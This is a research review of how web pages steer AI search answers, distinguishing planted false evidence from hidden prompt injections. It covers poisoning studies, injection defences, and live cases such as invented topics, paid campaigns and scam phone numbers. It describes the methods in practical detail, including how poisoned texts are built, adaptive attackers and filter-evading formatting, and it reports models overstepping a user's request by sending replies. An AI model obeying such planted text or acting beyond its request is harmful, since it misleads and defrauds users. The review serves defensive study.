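A grounding reward relies on a checker that reads text an attacker may have written. *FaithRL* (2026), which is separate from Nie and colleagues' method of the same name, lets the answering model use its own knowledge but tells the checker to ignore world knowledge. A false claim from the page can therefore pass without any attempt to trick the checker.

A page could also contain a hidden instruction for the checker, such as one to mark every claim as supported. If the checker followed it during training, the agent would earn reward for citing that page, whatever the agent claimed. MedAgent-R1's checker is a small classifier that only outputs a probability, so it can't follow instructions, though a page could still be worded to mislead it. CaRR uses DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model, to read the cited pages. DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts on support matched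 human ones for 95.1% of 164 facts, but those came from runs without any attack.

Experiments on related tasks suggest that the risk is real. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) inserted an instruction naming a verdict into prompts about human rights cases. Five fairly small models gave that verdict 73% to 96% of the time. They would often have given it anyway, so the better measure is how often the instruction changed a model's verdict, which was 18.5% to 41.4% of the time. These models were deciding legal cases, and a checker with a narrower task may be harder to divert.

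Text can mislead a judge even when it contains no instructions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date. Judges caught fewer errors when a line in the record falsely described the document as in force, even though they had both the old and the new document. They also caught fewer when the line truthfully said that no replacement was recorded. The paper cites other work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect depends on the task and the form of the text.

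Developers can make the checker harder to manipulate. *Loyal Agents* (2026) prompts its judge to treat quoted text as untrusted data and not to follow any instructions in it. The prompt also lists clean evidence separately from persuasive material and allows only the clean evidence to count as support. This separation would stop false claims as well as hidden instructions, but someone has to sort the material first.

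### Training on live pages

Some developers let agents search the live web during training, which gives outsiders a chance to influence what the agents learn. Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained an agent this way on 2,234 questions from a public dataset. The agent attempted each question 24 times, eight in each of three passes through the data. An attacker could read the questions in advance and publish pages aimed at them.

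Under CaRR, an agent would earn nothing if it took a wrong final answer from a page. A patient attacker could instead publish short, accurate pages that answer many questions directly. Agents that open and cite these pages would reach the right answer quickly, and training could make them more likely to rely on that site or on pages written in that style. The attacker could then change a page after training. When the task is to write a report and no reference answer exists, an agent could earn reward even for citing a false page, so the attacker might not need to publish accurate pages first.

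If all eight attempts cite the same page and earn the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing from them. A page influences training when only some attempts find it, or when some follow it and others don't.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that agents can retrieve the same editable pages, such as a popular Reddit thread, for many related questions. The paper studies agents already in use, but a comment on such a thread could also reach many attempts during training.

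Manipulated content can also enter training through recorded examples. MedAgent-R1, CaRR and EchoSpec begin by fine-tuning on the runs of stronger models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called environment poisoning, in which a hidden instruction corrupts a teacher agent while developers record its runs, and a student agent then learns the corrupted behaviour. Keeping only runs with correct answers would remove some corrupted runs, but not one that answers correctly and also recommends a product.

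Training without access to the live web closes most of these routes and may not reduce performance much. Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained their agent only on fixed collections of Wikipedia and scientific papers, then tested it with online search. It performed about as well as DR Tulu's agent of the same size. This protects the agent only during training, since the finished agent still reads whatever the live web returns.

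None of these papers measures what an agent learns when an outsider's pages earn reward, or when a page misleads the reward checker. It is also unclear how far the risk extends to commercial assistants. OpenAI and DeepMind described in detail how they trained WebGPT and GopherCite, but those were research systems from 2021 and 2022. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, contributed to CaRR, but the paper applies the reward to versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Large developers have therefore studied these rewards, but the papers don't show how much weight they give to support from sources when they train commercial products.

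## False evidence and hidden instructions

Suppose one web page gives Claude Shannon's birth year as 1917. Another gives the correct year, 1916, but also has a line telling AI systems to answer 1917. Either page can make a model give the wrong year. The first is false evidence, which misleads the model about the answer, while the second contains a hidden instruction, which changes the model's task. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a paper on planting false texts, also distinguishes "declarative misinformation" from prompt injection.

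An instruction is "hidden" if the user didn't give it, even if it is plainly visible on the page. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) lists visibility to the user as one of nine ways in which injected instructions differ.

### Commands, claims and cases in between

Grammar is a poor guide to the difference, since recipes and manuals are full of commands. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete earlier output, which belongs in the manual for a disk utility but not in a news story.

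A better test is to suppose that everything the page asserts is true and ask whether the user would then want what the model did. If so, the page worked as false evidence. If not, the model obeyed a hidden instruction.

A fake customer-service notice might list a fraudster's phone number as an airline's. This is false evidence, even if the notice includes an instruction for passengers to call, because the user would want the model to pass on the number if it really were the airline's. An agent that can make payments might also act on such a notice, so false evidence can change a model's actions as well as its answers.

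A page saying "assistants should recommend X" is harder to classify. A model might recommend X because it obeys the sentence or because it takes the sentence as a sign that X is good. The page might also claim that X has the best results in town, and if that were true, the user might well want the recommendation. If the page gives no reason, it makes no claim that could be true, and the sentence can only work as an instruction. A researcher could test which explanation fits a given model by rewriting the sentence as an ordinary review that isn't addressed to anyone. If the model recommended X just as often, obedience would not explain the recommendations.

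In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) discuss an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is not hidden, but the approval may be false. They argue that many injections work this way, by making a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. For example, text that imitates a system message makes a false claim about its source.

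On that view, a hidden instruction is a kind of false evidence. In practice, though, a developer can decide in advance that the model should not follow instructions from any web page, but can't rule out other false evidence this way because nobody can settle beforehand what is true about every subject a page might cover. The refund email is a borderline case because colleagues sometimes do have the authority they claim.

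### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the approach that later research on false evidence followed. An attack works only if the system retrieves the planted text and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Each planted text therefore had two parts, one that resembled the question so the system would retrieve it and one that stated the false answer as fact. With five such texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions in Natural Questions.

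Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that this system retrieved only five texts at a time, so the planted ones could fill the model's whole input. The 97% is therefore a poor measure of how well a model weighs false evidence against true evidence. Korn planted one text per question and had a standard RAG system retrieve ten. The planted text portrayed the sources that gave the true answer as outdated. On 921 questions, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time in the standard system, but only 24.4% of the time in a system where the model writes code to go through all the passages on the topic. Both systems used GPT-5-mini and answered about 92% of the questions correctly without the attack, so the same model can be easier or harder to fool depending on how it reads the passages.

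The number of pages with the correct answer also matters. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on a collection of texts before and after adding more texts that contained the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's basic version fell from 62% to 11%, while that of the attack Korn used fell from 88% to 50%.

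### How untreated models respond to false text

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* found that GPT-4o abandoned 56.8% of its correct memories when all the retrieved text was false. But in a control with three ordinary Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o also answered incorrectly on 37.8% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B on 41.7%. The false passages added about 19 and 15 percentage points, respectively. The study selected the ordinary passages automatically, so some may not have contained the answer, and it counted any wrong answer as an abandoned memory, whether or not it matched the false text. The 56.8% therefore probably overstates the effect of the false text.

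False passages also made wrong answers sound more confident. On a confidence scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher when the model read false passages instead of ordinary ones.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether small models can protect themselves by declining to answer. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters each received five passages and an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing from all five, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage was altered to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted wrong answer and only 3% were right.

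The instruction failed because it has the model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage does. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of questions answered only to 37.8%. Comparing each answer with the model's memory reduced it to 13.3%, but the models then declined to answer about half the questions they could have answered correctly from accurate passages.

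*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages and altered between zero and three of them. The second column of the table covers only the questions the model answered correctly with the original passages.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a planted error | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
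| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The test is small, with only 37 different questions, but it has useful controls. Without any passages, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from memory. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time. It followed the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages so strictly that its memory did not protect it from false ones. The model repeated a changed name or number in 15.2% of cases, but an inserted "not" in only 1.1%.

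In both experiments, the model had little or no honest evidence to compare with the false text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* found that models answering health questions could stay accurate when given helpful documents along with the adversarial ones. The models also resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, perhaps because developers had trained them on that subject.

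### One false summary against scattered records

In *DRNOISE*, one false summary made agents abandon answers they could otherwise work out from scattered records, although the summary contained no instructions. The researchers also varied the prompt and the kind of document that contained the false claim. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The last column covers the 81 tasks the model had solved without the false document.

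| Change | Correct, out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the claim is in a trade publication) | 12 | 84.0% |
| Claim in a hesitant, anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| Claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |

The anonymous post still fooled the agent more than half the time, and a document that looked like an official audit was no more effective than one that looked like a trade publication. The last instruction worked much better than the general one, but it warned about the same kind of document that contained the false claim. An attacker who knew about the instruction could forge a record instead of a summary.

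*DRNOISE* also includes a simple model of why the truth is at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent needs $m$ successful searches to disprove a false claim, and before each one it has a probability $s$ of stopping and accepting the claim. The chance that it ends up with the false answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With $s$ at 0.3, the chance is 30% if settling the question takes one search and 76% if it takes four. Raising the search limit wouldn't help, because the agent stops before reaching it. The formula assumes that every search succeeds and that the agent always accepts the truth once it has proof. The second assumption doesn't always hold. In two of the three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though its searches had already returned text that disproved it.

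### Losing the right answer without adopting the false one

Attack success rate counts only the cases where the agent gives the attacker's chosen answer, so it can miss much of the harm. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attacker, a language model that revises its approach based on how a search agent responded to earlier forgeries. In each round, the attacker wrote a forged document for each question, and the system placed it among the agent's search results. The agent had a description of the strategies from the previous round.

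The table shows what happened to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 multi-step questions, with two non-adaptive attacks for comparison.

| Attack | Correct and unaffected | Used the forgery as evidence | Gave up because of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | – | – |
| Answer swapped in a genuine document | 67 | 8 | 18 |
| Persuasive forged document | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Adaptive attack, third round | 9 | 6 | 81 |

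The adaptive attack left the agent with almost no usable answers, although it had the lowest adoption rate of the three attacks. The first column is strict, since an answer counts only if it is correct and the forgery played no part in the reasoning. Still, an assistant that says the sources conflict and declines to answer would satisfy someone who wants to hide a product recall, even if the assistant accepts no false claims.

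GLM-5.1 was correct and unaffected on only 30 questions in the first round, when it had no description of the attacks, but on 79 in the third. So a warning can help a capable model a great deal. Unlike an ordinary publisher, the attacker could learn from records of the agent's reasoning and didn't have to get its page ranked by a public search engine.

### Hidden instructions and the defences against them

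Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. They showed that an attacker who never touched the user's prompt could place text in the material an application reads and use it to take control of the application, extract data or stop the application from working. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) summarizes several of the routes they described. An attacker can leave the instruction in a page that the system may retrieve, send it directly, for instance by email, or use a short instruction to make the model fetch a longer one. A web publisher would naturally use the first route.

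The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's prompt, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one long text. Developers have tried to restore the boundaries between them in three main ways.

One defense is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should not follow any instructions in text from tools or web pages. In a typical example, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains an unrelated command. The preferred response gives the summary, and the rejected one carries out the command. Meta's SecAlign trains on such pairs with DPO, the same method that Context-DPO used to make models follow false passages.

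Another defence is to mark untrusted text. The system puts retrieved pages between special markers, or changes their text in some regular way, and tells the model to treat anything marked this way as material to read and never as instructions. This needs no training, but, as Rai notes of defences in the prompt, it depends on the model keeping data and instructions apart.

The third is a separate detector that screens pages before the model reads them. Rai's detector reads the user's question together with the retrieved text, because the same sentence can be harmless in one setting and an attack in another. In a test of 120 sentences that each appeared in both settings, it judged 75% of them correctly in both, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter.

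Training can work well against the attacks it covers. *TRACER* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on attacks presented in different ways and cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1%. But protection learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Attacks on a model trained to resist malicious follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time when they arrived as follow-up messages and 53% of the time when they arrived as retrieved text.

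Adaptive attacks have succeeded much more often than fixed ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, which had a success rate under 1%. When they used an automated attacker that kept adjusting the story around its request, the success rate rose to 96.7%. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore injected text held up better against adaptive attacks when the training targeted the model's internal activations. *TRACER*'s training also kept much of its benefit against adaptive attacks, but some still succeeded.

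Defensive training can have side effects too. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the user asked an assistant only to summarize some emails, so it should not have sent any replies. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama 3.3 70B replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign's version replied 88.2% of the time. Without the false claim, the rates were only slightly lower, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so SecAlign had apparently made the model worse at respecting the limits of the user's request. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but the SecAlign version reported only 54.6% of the attempts to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

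Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An agent that ignores every claim of approval will ignore the real ones, and an attacker can imitate any kind of claim the agent accepts. The argument is informal, and it applies only if the agent can't check the claim, for example by asking the department head.

### Why these defences miss plain false evidence

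None of the three methods is designed to catch a wrong birth year for Shannon, who was born in 1916. A detector looks for signs of a command, and a false year has none. Rai's detector caught 99.4% of the attacks in its own test set, but when Rai ran it on 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, it flagged only two (0.7%). The same model had flagged 14.3% of them before it was trained as a detector, so the training seems to have made it less likely to flag text that contains no instructions.

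Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found the same gap in a system that stores notes for an AI agent to use later. Its screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions but let through all 360 false notes in the test. One of them gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The false notes made up only 1.2% of the collection, but they cut the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because catching the wrong playlist count would require already having the correct one, which would make the note unnecessary.

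Ranking instructions by source doesn't help either, because it only determines which instructions the model follows. Every web page has the same rank, so a date of 1916 on Wikipedia has no advantage over 1917 on a stranger's page. Marking a page as untrusted tells the model not to obey it, but the user still wants an answer based on what the page says. The system could exclude untrusted text altogether, but that text may contain the information needed for the task, as *The Devil is in the Context* notes, and it usually does when the model answers from the web.

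A model that never follows instructions in web pages could still treat every claim in them as true. A buyer therefore can't use a low success rate for prompt injection to judge how easily a competitor could change the product's answers with false claims.

### Which of the two a grounding reward affects

A grounding reward acts directly on false evidence, but its effect on hidden instructions is less obvious. Suppose a page contains an instruction to recommend a clinic but no information about the clinic's quality. If the model obeys and writes that the clinic is the best in town, a strict checker will find no support for the sentence, and the reward will fall. But if an instruction makes an agent send an email, the answer may contain no claim for the checker to assess. The share-supported reward therefore does little to encourage a model to obey a page's instructions, and sometimes discourages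 it.

There could still be an indirect effect, because a model that is repeatedly rewarded for relying on retrieved text might come to treat that text as authoritative in general, including its commands. None of the studies described here trained a model with a grounding reward and then tested it on hidden instructions. But the results for SecAlign and Rai's detector show that training against one problem can make a model worse at a related one, so it would be unwise to assume there is no effect.

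In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether a model trusts text more when it arrives as a tool result, as web pages often do. Claude Opus 5 had to name an item's colour code or abstain. The conversation contained a wrong code and no way to check it. In the first experiment, Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came in an earlier assistant message. In a repeat four days later, Claude gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 trials, respectively.

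A third experiment suggested that this result depended on the user having presented the record as material for the task, rather than on any special authority of tool results. The user announced two records in advance and asked Claude to inspect both, one in a tool result and one in plain text. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The pages a search assistant retrieves usually have the same endorsement, because the user has asked a question that the system chose to answer by searching.

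Labelling the tool result as unchecked didn't reduce the errors, which occurred in 15 of 24 trials. It did make Claude less likely to use the record when the code was right, with 3 correct answers in 12 trials, compared with 11 without the label. In a separate run where Claude could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong code. These results come from one model on an artificial task, and no tool can check every claim on the open web so reliably.

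## Cases of web content made to steer AI answers

Most laboratory experiments skip or simplify the step of getting a search engine to return the manipulated page. Cases on the live web include this step, so they best test the argument's second premise, that someone with a stake in how a question is answered can get a page retrieved for it. Most of these cases involve false evidence rather than hidden instructions.

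### A hot-dog championship that never took place

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he got both to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist. He had spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him admitting that every word was a lie. He based the ranking on a made-up "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship".

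The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the joke article as fact, while Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. Claude may have recognized the joke, or its search may never have returned the page.

Germain had chosen an easy target because almost nobody had asked the question. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line. A search engine therefore had little else to return, and no model could have learned of a different champion in training. If he had claimed to be the world's best tennis player, thousands of pages would have contradicted him.

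### Three planted topics and ten AI systems

A test at Fudan University in China shows how much the topic matters. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted articles on three topics:

- The "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering method that supposedly reduces cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity.
- The question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles gave the made-up statistic that AI tools already complete 91.3% of these programmers' tasks.
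- An invented split keyboard that supposedly reduces wrist pressure by 62.3%.

The researchers published one article on each topic on nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese platforms. They used ChatGPT to draft the articles, then edited them. Each article had a question-and-answer section and at least three details that lend authority, such as statistics or quotations. Before publishing, the researchers checked that none of the ten AI systems they were testing already gave information about the invented protocol or keyboard, or repeated the planted details about programmers.

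They then asked every system the same questions each day for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained one of its invented details. The next table counts only answers from the day a system first cited an article on the topic, so its percentages are higher.

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers with an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
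| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools for the English-language web cited the made-up protocol and that the other topics mostly failed. People had already written a great deal about AI and programmers, which probably diluted the planted articles on that topic. The keyboard was also made up, but a person asking which keyboard to buy can get an answer about real ones. Liu and colleagues warn that the topics differ in several ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of competition from existing content.

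Some systems cited the articles on the protocol without repeating much from them:

| System | Answers that cited an article | Answers with an invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (only 5 answers) | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |

DeepSeek and Qwen never cited the protocol articles. Perplexity, Google AI and ChatGPT cited them much more often than the planted text changed their answers.

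Even the last column may overstate how often a system was fooled, because it would include an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure but warned that it came from an unknown institute. The researchers measured whether planted material appeared and did not assess whether it would persuade a reader.

### Nine of ten later topics succeeded

The first test overstates how often planted topics fail. Liu and colleagues later invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a photography project. They published one post per topic on each of the three sites that had worked best, which were YouTube, the Chinese news portal Sohu and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Over seven days, 32% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post and 29% contained an invented detail.

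For nine of the ten topics, between three and eight systems cited a post. The photography project had the highest citation rate, at 58% of answers. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, got no citations, apparently because the systems misread or rewrote its name and searched for something else.

A topic counted as a success if even one of its 210 answers cited a post or contained an invented detail. This is a lenient criterion, but the overall rates show that most successful topics had many more than one such answer.

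In both tests, fewer systems cited the invented products than the other invented subjects. Three systems cited the keyboard, three a smart door latch, four a toy and none the storage box. At least five cited each of the shops, places, media projects and the one abstract concept. Invented products may be harder to get cited because systems can answer with real products instead, though four products are too few to be sure.

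DeepSeek cited nothing in either test. Its search may not have found the posts, or it may have found them and used other sources.

### A site the system already cites

To choose where to plant content, the researchers first asked the ten systems 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. On Wenxin, the assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, 20 websites accounted for 70.8% of citations. DeepSeek's citations were the most widely spread, with 20.5% going to its top 20 sites. The most-cited site was Reddit on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao, on Wenxin.

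On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of an AI system's ten most-cited sites. The researchers tried to open accounts on 22 platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. Most either reviewed a new post within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing it.

Some platforms kept newcomers out. Reddit communities required a record of well-received posts and were strict about deleting material. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers, Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media, and Sina Blog blocked registration. Reddit's high rank among AI citations therefore does not prove that a new account can easily plant a claim there, although an established account might.

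To test how much the site matters, the researchers wrote matching pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a site the AI systems often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. Even the most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before a system used any of them. On a self-hosted WordPress blog, 40 posts received no citations within a week.

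Yet Germain had succeeded with a single article on his own website. Even less had been written about his subject than about the destinations, which were real places. A BBC reporter's site may also have had links and readers that a blog set up for an experiment lacked. Either difference could explain his success, and publishing the hot-dog article on a new blog would help to separate them.

Publishing more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The researchers posted between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented technologies. The technology with one article got 24 citations, and the technology with 20 articles got 128, about five times as many. Each technology had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles.

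### A campaign for $14

A publisher can also pay someone else to steer AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised help with appearing in AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimization (GEO). The researchers made up a medical-imaging technique called PedoSAT and paid one provider $14 to promote it.

Within 28 minutes of the payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This single purchase, with one confirmed system, can't establish how often such services work, but it shows that a campaign can be cheap and fast.

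In the first test, the researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol on day 15, when the measurements ended. Liu and colleagues suggest that cached copies or an outdated search index could explain this.

They reported their findings to the operators of all ten systems. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account in future work on their products. Southern (2026) reported in June, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, that Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine.

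### Fake customer-service numbers

Scammers have used the same methods to steal money. The OECD's August 2025 incident record, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, describes people who called support numbers shown in Google's AI-written search summaries, reached someone posing as a company representative and lost money.

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape traced scam phone numbers in AI answers to planted web pages. According to its announcement, carried in AM 920 The Answer's *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, an AI assistant was asked for the official Emirates reservations number. It gave the number of a scam call centre and labelled it official. It gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways.

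According to Gizmodo's summary of Aurascape's report, scammers wrote short questions and answers that a model can easily process, repeated the airline's name and the phone number several times, and put the text on trusted websites, including hacked government and university sites. Gizmodo's own quick test didn't produce a fake number.

The largest reported campaign, called Dark Sourcery, came to light in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social media and on government and university websites. The scammers put emojis and unusual characters in the phone numbers they posted to get past filters, but AI systems could still read them.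 The call centres behind the numbers offered help with ordinary requests such as cancelling a flight, but charged far more than the real company.

The posts targeted 374 brands, but that figure doesn't show for how many of them an AI system gave out a false number, or how often. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) quotes a similar warning from search optimization specialist Lily Ray, who said scammers were flooding forums and other sites that publish users' posts.

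According to Globes, Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said their own systems hadn't been breached and the problem wasn't theirs to solve.

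OpenAI was right that one bad answer is little evidence of how often a system gives bad answers. But a scam could still make money if an assistant gave the false number to only one user in fifty, and anyone repeating the query would usually get a good answer. Asking the same questions every day for a week, as Liu and colleagues did, would give a usable rate of bad answers.

A wrong phone number also doesn't prove that someone planted a page, because the number may be out of date or made up. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test in which seven AI systems answered 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The Aurascape case is stronger evidence of planting because the assistant gave the same fraudulent number for two airlines, which is hard to explain as a chance invention.

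The same kind of fraud affects shopping. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found fake online shops in AI-generated answers.

### When other sources disagree

Many companies now publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the AI answers citing such lists left the company that wrote the list out of their recommendations. Rijo also reports that Google's AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less than before.

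Ahrefs, a company that sells search-optimization software, had more success with planted stories in an experiment. According to PPC Land, the company invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei in 2025, spread conflicting stories about it, and asked eight AI systems 56 questions. Almost all the systems used some of the invented claims, even though Xarumei's official website denied them.

Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes the three planted stories. One had made-up endorsements from Elon Musk and the actor Emma Stone. Another was a Reddit post in which a supposed insider named a founder and described a workshop in Seattle. The third was a Medium article that debunked the obvious lies and then slipped in new ones, including a different founder and a warehouse in Portland. A reader who checked the debunking would find it sound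 and might then trust the rest of the article.

The systems' scores are harder to interpret. Search Engine Journal pointed out in a critique that Claude scored 100% for scepticism because it did not visit the company's site. Perplexity got about 40% of the questions wrong in the first test because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, which may have been a sensible guess at a misspelling.

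The systems also had no true answer to find, because Ahrefs had invented both the official website and the stories that contradicted it. The experiment therefore measured whether the systems trusted a company's account of itself over what others wrote about it. Trusting the company's account is usually wise on the question of who founded it, but much less so on whether its products are good.

A crowded market doesn't fully protect against planted claims either. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products. This is an exception to the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results, where existing coverage seemed to weaken planted claims.

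### Errors without an attacker, and attacks without a measured effect

False claims can spread to AI answers even when nobody is trying to plant them. Ray writes in Search Engine Journal that Perplexity told her about a "Perspectives" update to Google's search engine in September 2025 that never happened. When she questioned the system further, its answers seemed to indicate that there had been no such update. She suspects that automated websites copied a made-up detail from one AI-written article, and that more such sites then copied them. Perplexity's chief executive responded to her post about the error and told his head of search about it.

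These copies repeat earlier claims, and a model that follows them makes the same mistake as one that follows an attacker's pages. But researchers would overestimate manipulation if they counted every false answer with a supporting page as a case of it, because AI answers are wrong for many reasons. ProPublica cites an analysis reported in *The New York Times* that found Google's AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten, though Google said the study had "serious holes".

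With political campaigns, by contrast, it is easier to find proof that someone tried to steer AI answers than proof that it worked. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. It put out 73 of its roughly 100 reports within two days, none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

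*The Guardian* reported on the site in August 2026 and called it an effort to prepare chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The site's purpose and funding are well documented, but estimating its effect would require asking chatbots the same questions before and after it appeared. It would also require checking that any change came from the site's reports, since other publishers make similar arguments.

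### Why the cases can't identify the cause

The successful cases mostly share three conditions: few competing pages, a specific question, and a site that AI systems already cite. Germain's article wasn't on such a site, and the deodorant brand apparently had many competing pages, so neither condition is strictly necessary. The three conditions mainly help a page reach the model and face little opposition there, and they would do so whether or not developers had trained the model with a grounding reward.

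An invented subject is also a poor test of how such a reward affects f, the probability that a model follows a page that contradicts its memory. No model has a memory of the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so the articles have nothing to contradict. Researchers use invented subjects because any later mention almost certainly comes from their own articles. The model's only protection is to abstain or add a warning when the evidence is thin. A reward could still matter, because training can make a model less likely to abstain, as it did in some of the experiments on search agents.

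We also can't infer the effect of training rewards from differences between systems. Grok cited the protocol articles in 94% of answers and ChatGPT in 35%, but Grok also cited about 52 pages per question in the earlier survey, compared with ChatGPT's 13. Citing more pages gives a system more chances to include a planted one. The companies also use different search indexes, filters and prompts, and they seldom disclose what they reward in training.

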